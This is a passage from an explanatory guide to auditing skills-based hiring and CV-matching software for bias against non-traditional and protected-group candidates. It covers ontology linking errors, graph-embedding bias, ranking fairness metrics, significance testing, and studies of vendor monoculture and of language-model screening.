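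The *Taxonomy Evaluation Document* from the UK government's Taxonomy Oversight Group found that the January 2022 version of ESCO had 17 terms related to arranging music therapy sessions. It warned that overlapping entries make it much harder to compare jobs and a person's transferable skills. If the software links the vacancy to one of these entries and the CV to another, an exact comparison won't match them. The group still endorsed ESCO, partly for its rich skill descriptions, and noted that the European Commission had begun removing duplicates.

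Broad skill entries help career changers by grouping related experience, but they can also hide that a candidate lacks the particular skill a job needs. For example, O\*NET has a general element for programming, while ESCO lists individual languages.

An examiner can test the effect by merging entries that describe the same activity and ranking the candidates again. If B moves from 90th to 40th, the original rank depended heavily on how the ontology divided the work. People who know the job should check the merged groups, because a group that is too broad could raise B's rank for no good reason.

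### Phrases linked to the wrong entry

Suppose B's CV says "ran battalion stores", meaning B managed a unit's supplies. The software looks for the nearest entry in the ontology. The entries and scores below are invented.

| Nearest entry | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Manage a retail store | 0.62 |
| Manage warehouse stock | 0.58 |
| Command military units | 0.55 |

Most normalisation software accepts the nearest entry only if its similarity exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60 the software matches B to shop manager, and at 0.65 it finds no match. No threshold produces the right answer, because the right entry is only the second nearest.

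Suppose the vacancy lists five skills, and the software has correctly linked B's other phrases to four of them. One common score divides the number of skills that B and the vacancy share by the number of distinct skills across both lists. A correct link for the fifth skill would give B 5/5, or 1.00. With no match, B scores 4/5, or 0.80. A wrong match adds a sixth distinct skill, so B scores 4/6, or 0.67. A filter that requires "manage warehouse stock" would remove B whether the match is missing or wrong.

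The wrong match also does harm that is harder to spot. B may start to receive vacancies for shop managers, and a recruiter may ask about retail experience that B never claimed. A missing match is easier to detect because the system can record it. Johary and colleagues, for example, accept an occupation code on the first attempt if the classifier's confidence is above 0.45, and label the job "unknown" if a second attempt also fails. An examiner can count these labels by group. If the system also searches the original text, it may still find B despite the missing match.

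Choosing a threshold is difficult because genuine synonyms can have low similarity. In *Grading the Unannotated*, Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026) collected 14,423 pairs of ESCO labels that share few words but are supposed to mean the same thing. "Pest management techniques" and "extermination methods" scored only 0.56. A threshold of 0.5 removed 20.7% of the pairs, but the researchers read 30 pairs from the full set and judged only about 10% invalid. If that small sample is representative, at least half of the removed pairs were genuine synonyms.

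High scores can mislead too. Veys and colleagues ran a competition in which software ranked ESCO skills for phrases and sentences. They found errors caused by shared words. One system linked a software "cut-over" to "operate cutting equipment". Linking "stores" to retail is the same kind of mistake. One mid-ranked system placed an unrelated skill in its top five for 15% of queries, compared with 4% for the winner.

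ESCO's labels can also mislead. "Guide staff" looks like a match for B, who led a team, but its description is about informing staff of the rules on grants. Developers still have a reason to embed labels alone. When *Enhancing Job Matching* (Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) compared whole sentences from adverts with ESCO, labels alone put a correct skill first 22.1% of the time, and labels with descriptions 19.8%. It got better results for skills by first picking out the skill phrase and then linking only that phrase.

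These accuracy figures are probably too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues' best system put the expected skill first 23.6% of the time, but they found that some of the answers rejected by strict scoring were reasonable. Others were poor, such as "sell bicycles" for "You can ride a bike". Jouffroy and colleagues compared Malt's system with experts' choices, and it guessed wrong for 19.1% of phrases, doing better in video games than in communication. The system's language model is also given the skills that usually appear alongside a phrase on the platform. That normally helps, but it could make B's match worse if most people who write "stores" work in retail.

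The examiner can reuse the 400 phrases from the check for missing skills. Reviewers mark each link as right, wrong or absent, reading the entry's description as well as its label. If 20% of the non-traditional phrases and 10% of the conventional ones have wrong links, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. The examiner should repeat the count at several thresholds, since a higher threshold may simply turn wrong links into absent ones.

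A language model can help with a larger sample. Veys and colleagues had a model answer up to four yes-or-no questions about each pair: whether the skill belongs to the same field, whether the text mentions the activity, whether the level of detail is right, and whether the skill means the same as one a human had already chosen. The model's grades were within one point of a human expert's for 90% of pairs, but it was more often too generous (29% of cases) than too strict (12%). People should therefore still read the links that determine whether someone is shortlisted.

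### Edges that copy past patterns

Even when B's phrases are matched to the right entries, the result depends on the edges around those entries. Developers derive edges from expert judgements, skills that appear together, or people's activity on a platform. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a graph that connects members to their skills, their past jobs, the jobs they applied for, and the recruiters with whom they had positive interactions. If recruiters rarely contact former soldiers, B will have few edges to recruiters, and past recruiting decisions will affect the ranking even if nobody trains the text model on them.

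Edges based on skills that appear together also need care. *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2024) uses American occupational surveys to infer which skills depend on others. Suppose 40 of 100 occupations need maths, 10 need programming and nine need both. The chance that a programming occupation needs maths is 90% (9/10), while the chance that a maths occupation needs programming is about 23% (9/40). Because the first chance is higher, the method draws an arrow from maths to programming, as if programming depended on maths.

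But the two fractions have the same numerator, so the arrow always runs from the more common skill to the rarer one. Suppose 40 of the 100 occupations need maths, 10 need driving and four need both, as chance would predict. Then 40% of the driving occupations need maths and 10% of the maths occupations need driving, although the skills are unrelated. Hosseinioun and colleagues state that unrelated skills give equal probabilities, but that is true only if the skills are equally common. Their statistical filters may remove many chance links, and any developer who uses this method needs such a filter. Hosseinioun and colleagues also warn that an arrow may reflect the order in which people learn skills or the seniority of jobs, and that they did not observe individual workers learning. A matcher that treats the arrows as prerequisites could mark B down for learning the same work by another route.

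For each type of edge, the examiner should find out where it came from, when the developer last updated it and how much it affects the ranking. The examiner can measure that effect by removing one type at a time and ranking the candidates again. If removing the edges based on recruiters' behaviour moves non-traditional candidates up the ranking without bringing in people who can't do the job, those edges probably reflect recruiters' habits more than they help identify suitable candidates.

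### How a graph network treats rare skills

Many graph systems use a graph neural network, which updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. In a simplified version, each node has one number, where 1 means civilian logistics and 0 means military work. In each round, the network averages a node's current number with the mean of its neighbours' numbers.

Suppose "stock control" starts at 0.6 and has 20 neighbours, 18 of them at 1 and two at 0. Their mean is 0.9, so the node moves halfway there, to 0.75. "Battalion stores accounting" also starts at 0.6, but its only neighbour is "infantry battalion", at 0, so it moves to 0.3. After a second round, this difference also shows in the values of the candidates linked to each skill. One wrong edge would distort the rare skill's value much more, since it could supply the entire mean, while for "stock control" it would be one neighbour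 in about 20.

Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, prove an upper limit on the chance that such a network prefers a particular wrong category to the right one. For a simplified network with one round of averaging, it works out as:

chance of error ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R ≥ s / (1 + 1/d)

Here d is the number of edges, and s measures how strongly the node and its neighbours point to the right category compared with random variation. If s is 4, the limit is 33% for a node with one edge and 21% for a node with 20. These are limits rather than predicted error rates, and they assume the model is right on average. The number of edges is only part of the explanation, because nodes also do better when their neighbours are varied and belong to the same category. B's military neighbours may not meet the second condition.

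The type of edge matters as well. *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied models that predict missing facts in a graph. On a standard benchmark, accuracy depended mainly on how often the correct answer appeared with the same relation in the training data, and much less on its other incoming edges. If a military skill had hundreds of "has skill" edges from former soldiers but only two "requires" edges from vacancies, such a model would probably struggle to predict that another vacancy requires it.

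Rare skills can make up most of a graph's entries. At Malt, the 8,298 rarest of 13,298 skills accounted for less than 3% of use, while the 1,000 most common accounted for 83%. But results are not always weaker for rare nodes. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) reports that nodes with few edges had more accurate links in embeddings based on random walks, in which software repeatedly follows edges from each node. This was probably because the same number of walks covered more of their small neighbourhoods.

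An examiner can find out which pattern applies by hiding one known skill edge for each of several hundred candidates and checking how often the system recovers it. The examiner should compare recovery rates between non-traditional and conventional candidates with similar numbers of edges. If the gap disappears in this comparison, sparse data is the likely cause, but if it remains, the problem is probably the content of the edges.

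### Social bias in graph embeddings

Knowledge graphs also contain patterns that involve protected groups. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) studied embeddings of two general knowledge graphs, Wikidata and Freebase. They first compared the professions that a model associated with Barack and Michelle Obama. This comparison labelled "military commander" as female, although all 1,077 military commanders in the data were men, because it depended too much on facts about two particular people.

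They then tried a better test. They moved each person's embedding slightly towards "male" and away from "female", and measured how the scores for different professions changed. With the simplest model, TransE, the change works out as:

change in score = step size × (male − female) · profession

Each word stands for that node's embedding, and the dot is the dot product, as in cosine similarity. Moving towards "male" raised the score for "banker", while moving towards "female" raised those for "nurse" and "homekeeper". The scores mostly followed the numbers of men and women in each profession, but "banker" had a stronger male association than "priest", even though a higher proportion of priests were men. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of such research, finds evidence that embeddings reproduce or amplify social biases in the graph.

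These graphs describe people with entries in public databases, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the bias is in a hiring system. The test could still be useful. If a job graph has nodes for education levels, an examiner can move B's embedding towards "degree" and away from "no degree", then see how far the score for "logistics coordinator" rises. A large rise would be worrying if the job doesn't require a degree. Cosine similarity between B and the job can miss this, because many graph models transform the candidate's embedding using a relation such as "has occupation" before scoring it against the job.

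### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

Biased skill ratings are older than embeddings. Before O\*NET, the US Department of Labor published the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. In its 1965 edition, each job's code ended with three digits for the complexity of its work with data, people and things, and lower numbers meant more complex work. Nursery-school teachers and foster mothers were coded .878, which meant that their work had no significant relationship to data or things and only a "serving" relationship to people.

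*Women's Work: Up From .878* (Witt and Naherny, 1975) reviewed how the dictionary analysed traditionally female occupations, and took its subtitle from this code. The ratings mattered because government employment offices used the dictionary to match people with jobs. Someone who had spent years looking after children could come to one of these offices with a code indicating almost no skill.

The US National Research Council's review *Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (1980) examined the dictionary more broadly, including sex bias in its ratings. It found that the scales for rating a job's complexity were vague because the Department of Labor had never defined "complexity", which left raters room to rely on their own assumptions about the work. The review concluded that the country still needed the dictionary but that its procedures required substantial improvement. Some people already thought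 the dictionary was obsolete, because the employment service planned to automate its offices using keywords instead of job titles.

The skills used in care work still seem to earn less than similar skills elsewhere. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2025) combined O\*NET ratings with American pay data for 2015 to 2024. Its measure of social skills covers coordination, negotiation, persuasion and understanding how others react. In business services, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's social skills went with 5.8% higher annual pay. In care work, the figure was 2.3% and not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for men and women.

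Low pay does not prove that anyone rated care workers' skills too low. Liepmann and Hegewisch suggest that these workers capture less of the value of their work because much of it benefits society as a whole. The result is still a reason not to measure skill by pay, because a matcher that infers seniority or the importance of skills from salaries will tend to undervalue experience in care. An examiner should check whether salary enters the score at any point and, if it does, rank the candidates again without it.

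### Gender Segregation Risk

In *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023) tested whether matching on skills would help people move between mainly male and mainly female occupations. They had no real matching data, so they simulated it from O\*NET's descriptions of work activities. Two random sets of five activities counted as a good match if they came from the same occupation and a bad match if they came from different ones. They split the resulting 3,940 pairs, half of them good matches, equally between training and testing.

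The nine models each combine one of three ways of turning text into numbers with one of three ways of measuring closeness. Bag of words counts words and short phrases. Word2vec gives each word an embedding, and Sentence-BERT also accounts for context. Cosine and Euclidean distance are fixed formulas, while metric learning adjusts its measure using the training pairs.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random good match scores higher than a random bad one. For Gender Segregation Risk, they found the 10 closest occupations to each occupation and averaged their shares of women. The risk is the correlation between that average and the share of women in the original occupation. A risk of 0 means that the share of women in someone's old occupation has no linear relationship with the average share in the suggested ones.

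| Text method | Closeness measure | AUC | Gender Segregation Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Metric learning | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Bag of words | Cosine | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Bag of words | Euclidean | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Word2vec | Metric learning | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Word2vec | Cosine | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Word2vec | Euclidean | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Sentence-BERT | Metric learning | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Sentence-BERT | Cosine | 0.94 | 0.70 |
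| Sentence-BERT | Euclidean | 0.90 | 0.67 |

All nine models had a risk above 0.5, and the more accurate models generally had higher risks, with a correlation of about 0.85. Adhikari and colleagues thought bag of words with metric learning offered the best compromise. Its risk was 0.60 and its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.70 and 0.94 for Sentence-BERT with cosine similarity.

Bag of words with cosine had the highest risk even though it isn't pretrained on general text, so stereotypes in a language model can't explain that result. It must come from the activities in O\*NET, either because mainly male and mainly female occupations involve different work or because the job analysts described similar work differently.

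The simulation leaves out much of what makes matching hard for non-traditional candidates. Both sides of every pair use O\*NET's wording, so phrases like "ran battalion stores" never appear. More seriously, it counts any match between different occupations as bad. A model that correctly rated B's work as a quartermaster as good preparation for logistics would lose accuracy. Some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and mobility therefore comes from how the simulation defines a good match.

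The correlation also doesn't measure how much the suggestions differ from one another. If three occupations are 10%, 50% and 90% female, and the occupations suggested for them average 45%, 50% and 55%, the correlation is 1 even though all three sets of suggestions are close to balanced. An examiner should also report the slope, which is the change in the suggested share for each percentage-point change in the original share. In this example it is only 0.125. A slope near 1 would mean the suggestions largely preserve the existing segregation.

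A high correlation can reflect real differences in skill. Dental assistants and nurses share clinical tasks, and a good matcher should place them closer to each other than to roofers. To separate skill from bias, the examiner could ask people who know both jobs in a pair to judge how much of the work carries over, using task descriptions without job titles. The examiner would then compare pairs with the same judged overlap. If the matcher scores a pair lower when one occupation is mostly male and the other mostly female, real skill differences are an unlikely explanation. If the scores are about the same, most of the correlation probably comes from the work itself, although the judges may share the assumptions that produced the .878 correlation.

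The same method works for B if the examiner replaces the share of women with the share of workers who have no degree. Adhikari and colleagues recommend studying educational background next. Some correlation would be legitimate because certain jobs legally require a degree, so the examiner should exclude those jobs before calculating it.

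## Choosing fairness measures for a ranked list

Bias in the training pairs, the ontology or the graph affects candidates only if it changes where they rank, so an examiner also has to measure the ranked list. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) divides any group measure for rankings into three steps: measure each group's share of the list, set the share it should have, and compare the two. Setting the target share is a judgement about fairness, and many disagreements between measures result from different targets.

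Most of the examples here use one vacancy with 100 applicants, of whom 60 have conventional careers and 40 have non-traditional ones. The employer shortlists the top 20, made up of 15 conventional applicants and five non-traditional ones.

### Impact ratio

The impact ratio compares the groups' chances of getting through:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

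Here the rates are 15/60, or 25%, and 5/40, or 12.5%, so the ratio is 0.5. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The calculation requires only the numbers of applicants and selections in each group. But an application form is unlikely to record whether someone's career is non-traditional, so the examiner has to tag the CVs using a written rule, preferably before seeing the ranks.

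A ranked list has no natural cut-off, and the ratio of non-traditional candidates' selection rate to that of other candidates can be 0.5 for the top 20 and 0.9 for the top 50 of the same ranking. The best cut-off is the number of CVs that recruiters open. The examiner also has to count everyone who applied. Suppose a degree filter removed 20 of the 40 non-traditional applicants before the ranking, and 5 of the rest were selected. Their selection rate is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the examiner counts only those who remained after the filter, the rate becomes 5/20, or 25%, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.

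The ratio is also a lenient test when most candidates pass. If the software passes 90% of one group and 75% of the other, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the warning level, even though the software rejects the second group 2.5 times as often.

### Skew in the top k

Recruiters pay most attention to the first few names, so it helps to check who they are. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a measure that they used at LinkedIn:

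skew at k = ln(group's share of the top k / desired share)

A skew of zero means the group has exactly the desired share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because skew is a logarithm, half and twice the desired share give values of the same size, -0.69 and 0.69.

Skew depends heavily on k, the number of top ranks it covers. Suppose the non-traditional candidates in the top ten are at ranks 5, 8 and 10. They make up 30% of the top ten but only 20% of the top five, so the skew at k = 5 is ln(0.2/0.3), or -0.41.

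| Top k | Non-traditional share | Skew, if the desired share is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | Undefined, because ln(0) does not exist |
| 5 | 20% | -0.41 |
| 8 | 25% | -0.18 |
| 10 | 30% | 0 |

An examiner who chose k after seeing the list could reach almost any conclusion, so it is better to fix k in advance, for example at the number of candidates on a recruiter's first screen. Small values of k also make the measure change in large steps. Thirty per cent of five places is 1.5 people, so the skew is -0.41 with one person and 0.29 with two, and it can never be zero.

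The desired share matters just as much. Non-traditional candidates are 40% of all the applicants, and with that target the skew at five is -0.69. Geyik and colleagues instead use the share among qualified candidates in their example, which has 32,000 qualified men and 48,000 qualified women. If the top 100 contains 20 men, the skew for men is ln(0.2/0.4), or -0.69. (The paper gives -0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

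For a single figure that covers the whole list, Geyik and colleagues offer NDKL, or normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ [D(i) / log₂(i + 1)]

D(i) measures the mismatch in the top i places. It is the sum, over all groups, of the group's share of those places times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the desired share. Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i + 1). For the list of ten, NDKL is 0.21, and about 94% of that comes from the first four places, which have no non-traditional candidates.

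Researchers still use NDKL, for example in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026). But it is harder to interpret than skew, and Geyik and colleagues point out that it does not show which group is disadvantaged. It also can't reach zero in the list of ten, because the non-traditional share of first place can only be 0% or 100%, not 30%.

### Exposure

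Exposure is the attention a candidate can expect at a given rank. A common formula is:

exposure at a rank = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

First place gets 1, fifth gets 0.39, eighth gets 0.32 and tenth gets 0.29. The three non-traditional candidates therefore average 0.33 and the seven conventional ones average 0.51, a ratio of 0.65.

This measure can show when a ranking turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six applicants for a software job. The three men have probabilities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 of being relevant to an employer, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men's average is only 0.03 higher, but ranking by these scores gives them an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, apparently meaning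 percentage points, since 0.39 is 45% below 0.71.

The calculation requires ranks, group labels and an assumption about how quickly attention falls down the list. The logarithm is a convention, and *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure. If a recruiter never looks past fifth place, the lower ranks get zero exposure and the ratio in the list of ten falls from 0.65 to 0.35. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions ways to measure attention instead of assuming it, such as eye-tracking or experiments that swap results between ranks. A company that logs which profiles its recruiters open can at least check whether the assumed curve is roughly right.

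The range of an exposure ratio also depends on the list's length and the groups' shares of it. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, examined eleven measures and found that none of those they plotted gave comparable values for lists of different lengths or with different group shares. In the list of ten, the lowest possible ratio is 0.58, with the three non-traditional candidates at ranks 8, 9 and 10, so 0.65 is close to the worst. In a list of 100 with 30 non-traditional candidates, the lowest possible ratio is about 0.67. A warning level of 0.8 therefore makes little sense for exposure ratios.

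Some versions of the measure allow more exposure for more suitable candidates. They divide each group's average exposure by its average relevance and compare the results. In the software example, the women's average relevance is 96% of the men's, so by this standard their average exposure should also be 96% of the men's, but it is only 55%.

According to *Fairness in Ranking*, most measures of this kind treat the relevance score as accurate. Suppose the matcher gives the three non-traditional candidates an average score of 0.52 and the seven conventional ones 0.80. The ratio of the scores is 0.65, the same as the ratio of the exposures, so the list counts as perfectly fair. If the matcher scored candidate B, the former quartermaster, too low because of military wording, this measure would not detect the error.

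### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity asks whether people who can do the job have the same chance of selection whatever their group:

selection rate among the qualified = qualified people selected / all qualified people

The examiner compares this rate between groups. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires equal selection rates among people who are not qualified.

This is probably the most relevant question for someone like B, since it takes account of ability without assuming that every group has the same share of qualified applicants. It is also the hardest to answer, because the examiner needs to know which rejected applicants were qualified.

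Suppose the company uses a model of its past hiring to decide who is qualified. The model classifies 30 of the 60 conventional applicants and 10 of the 40 non-traditional ones as qualified, including everyone on the shortlist. The shortlist contains 15 of those 30 and 5 of those 10, a rate of 50% for both groups, so it looks fair. Then people who know the job review all the applications. They agree with the model about the conventional applicants but find that 20 of the non-traditional ones are qualified. The non-traditional rate falls to 5/20, or 25%, and the ratio between the groups drops from 1 to 0.5.

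The shortlist is the same in both cases. The company's model missed ten able people because of selective labels, meaning it had hardly any outcomes for applicants like them. An audit that takes its definition of "qualified" from past hiring can therefore pass a system because it shares the system's mistake.

Independent review is one solution. Another is to let some applicants through at random and see how they do. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring software, recommended this in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*. Random selection gives better evidence than reading CVs but needs many people. Suppose an employer lets through 200 random applicants from each group and finds that 50 in each are qualified. If the software would have selected 25 of the qualified conventional applicants and 15 of the qualified non-traditional ones, their selection rates differ by 20 percentage points,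 with a margin of error of about 19 points.

### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, compares two rankings instead of two groups. An examiner might use it to see how much a list changes after an edit to the CVs or an update to the model. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain the measure, which one can write as:

RBO = (1 - p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d)

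A(d) is the proportion of names that the two lists share in their top d places, and the sum runs over every depth d. The persistence p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. Identical rankings score 1 and rankings with no names in common score 0. Calculating the score requires no group labels or judgements about ability.

Suppose two long lists differ only in the order of their top two candidates. They disagree at depth one and agree at every other depth, so with p set to 0.9, their rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 0.90. If instead one candidate falls from 10th to 60th and everyone in between moves up one place, the lists differ by one name at each depth from 10 to 59, and RBO is 0.98. That candidate has lost almost any chance of an interview, yet RBO is higher than after the swap, which probably didn't change who got an interview.

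RBO would also be 0.98 if B had risen from 60th to 10th, so an examiner should always report how far and in which direction the changed candidate moved as well. The examiner should also report the value of p, because with p at 0.5, swapping the top two candidates gives an RBO of 0.50 instead of 0.90.

Tied scores can inflate the measured overlap between two ranked lists. A matcher that counts shared skills will give the same score to everyone who has four of a job's five skills. If the software then orders tied candidates by ID number, they appear in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano compared this method with random tie-breaking on real search-engine rankings, and the choice changed RBO by more than normal rounding would in 10% of cases. For comparisons with a reference ranking, they provide a version of RBO that averages over all possible orders of the tied items. For comparisons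 where neither list is the reference, they provide another that corrects for the information lost through ties.

A high RBO does not mean a ranking is fair. A matcher that puts every non-traditional candidate last would score a perfect 1 if changing the names on the CVs did not change the ranking. Gasco and colleagues, who used RBO in TalentCLEF to compare rankings of CVs with masculine and feminine wording, give a similar warning about their own results.

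### What small groups do to significance tests

An impact ratio of 0.5 sounds alarming, but it could be chance. The usual test divides the difference in selection rates by the variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ - s₂) / √[s(1 - s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for all applicants. A z of at least 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For the shortlist of 20, z is 0.125/0.082, or 1.53, so the difference is not significant. Replacing three conventional candidates on the shortlist with non-traditional ones would make both rates 20% and raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1.

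A non-significant result does not mean the system is fair. If the true selection rates were 25% and 12.5%, a test on 60 and 40 applicants would detect the difference only about one time in three. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 2.17, which is significant at the 5% level. In very large groups, a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.8 even though the impact ratio is 0.96. An examiner should therefore report both the size of the gap and its statistical significance.

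Exposure in a single list is just as uncertain. Three people can occupy 120 different sets of ranks in a list of ten, and 11 of those sets give them no more exposure than ranks 5, 8 and 10. A random order would therefore do at least this badly about 9% of the time.

A single vacancy often attracts only a handful of non-traditional candidates. One solution is to compare the actual and expected numbers shortlisted within each job, then add up the differences. Suppose 20 jobs each have 40 applicants, eight of them non-traditional, and each employer shortlists ten. If group made no difference, each shortlist would include two non-traditional applicants on average, for a total of 40. If the actual total is 24, the shortfall is 16, more than three times the typical chance variation of about five, which no single job could have shown. But if some jobs favour the group and others disfavour it, the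 differences can cancel out, so the examiner should also look at how they vary between jobs.

### How pooling hides bias

Pooling applicants across jobs is riskier because it removes the comparison between groups within each job.

| | Conventional selected | Non-traditional selected | Non-traditional rate / conventional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Warehouse job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2 |
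| Both jobs pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1 |

The pooled ratio is 1, although the software favours one group by two to one for the office job and the other group by two to one for the warehouse job. A non-traditional applicant for the office job does not benefit when the software ranks similar people higher for the warehouse job.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups when there is none within any job. Suppose 50% of each group is selected for an office job and 10% of each group for a warehouse job. If 80 conventional and 20 non-traditional applicants apply for the office job, and 20 conventional and 80 non-traditional apply for the warehouse job, the pooled selection rates are 42% for conventional applicants and 18% for non-traditional ones, a ratio of 0.43.

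### The Stanford study of one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. The Stanford-led study covers 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

The tool assessed applicants using 12 or 16 online games instead of CVs. The games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client's role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend. On average, it recommended 58.2% of them. The researchers count applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers received about 2,400 applications per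 position and were unlikely to look at them.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, they found no ratio of recommendation rates below 0.8. The rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

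| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The totals are below 1,746 because Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of applicants had not stated theirs, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applicants. If every racial group in the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, the recommendations would have included another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

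The affected positions attracted many applicants, so 10.6% of positions account for 25.9% of Black people's applications. Of Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. Without it, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions instead of 82. An examiner who checks every vacancy for bias against several kinds of non-traditional candidates needs a similar correction.

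Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that the vendor had earlier analyzed its pooled data and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Harver, which now owns the vendor, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

The study is strong evidence against relying on pooled audits, but much weaker evidence about CV matching, because the games involve no job titles, qualifications or career gaps, and the results do not separate applicants by education or work history. Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that a process without CVs should in principle help people whose CVs hold them back. She suspects that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race, but the study can't show this.

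### Repeated rejection across employers

If many employers use one vendor, the same person may lose everywhere. To measure this, Bommasani and colleagues took people who had applied to the same number of positions and compared two figures:

observed rate = people rejected from every position / all these people

expected rate = (1 - s₁) × (1 - s₂) × … × (1 - sₖ)

The values s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates at the k positions. The expected rate is the chance of being rejected everywhere if each decision were independent. As a rough example, four positions that each reject 41.8% of applicants, the study's average, would all reject the same person 3% of the time. In the study, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten. The researchers calculated the expected rate from each position's actual selection rate, and the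 observed rate was higher for every number of applications they examined.

Part of the reason is that different companies shared 42 of the models and pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days, so a second application was often not a fresh test. But a higher rate than expected does not prove that shared software is the cause, because applicants also differ in ability. Suppose that half the applicants suit a type of work and half do not, and that each of four employers independently rejects 20% of the first half and 64% of the second. The average rejection rate is 42%, but all four would reject about 8.5% of applicants, not the 3% expected if every applicant had the same 42% chance of rejection.

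Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they could not separate the two explanations. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is of limited help because the researchers had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that could cause repeated rejection.

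The researchers also ran 939 people through 495 of the vendor's models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. However, when the simulation limited people to jobs connected to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

### Exclusion by language models

Different vendors can also make similar decisions if they use similar language models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (September 2026) tested ten open models from different developers. Each model received a vacancy and two candidate profiles and chose whom to call for an interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated each choice 20 times.

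They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time:

exclusion rate = excluded candidates / all candidates tested

The rate was 5.6% for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 17.3% for post-trained versions, which are trained further to be useful as assistants. If each model's preference were a coin toss, the rate would be about 1%. If all ten models always agreed, it would be about 50%, because one of the two candidates has to lose.

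Much of the increase may be harmless. Post-trained models gave more weight to skills, job titles and degree subjects, so their choices probably matched more often because they were better at identifying the stronger candidate. The differences between groups are more worrying, since the profiles were otherwise the same. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate averaged 14.5% for candidates under 35 and 20.1% for those over 45. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

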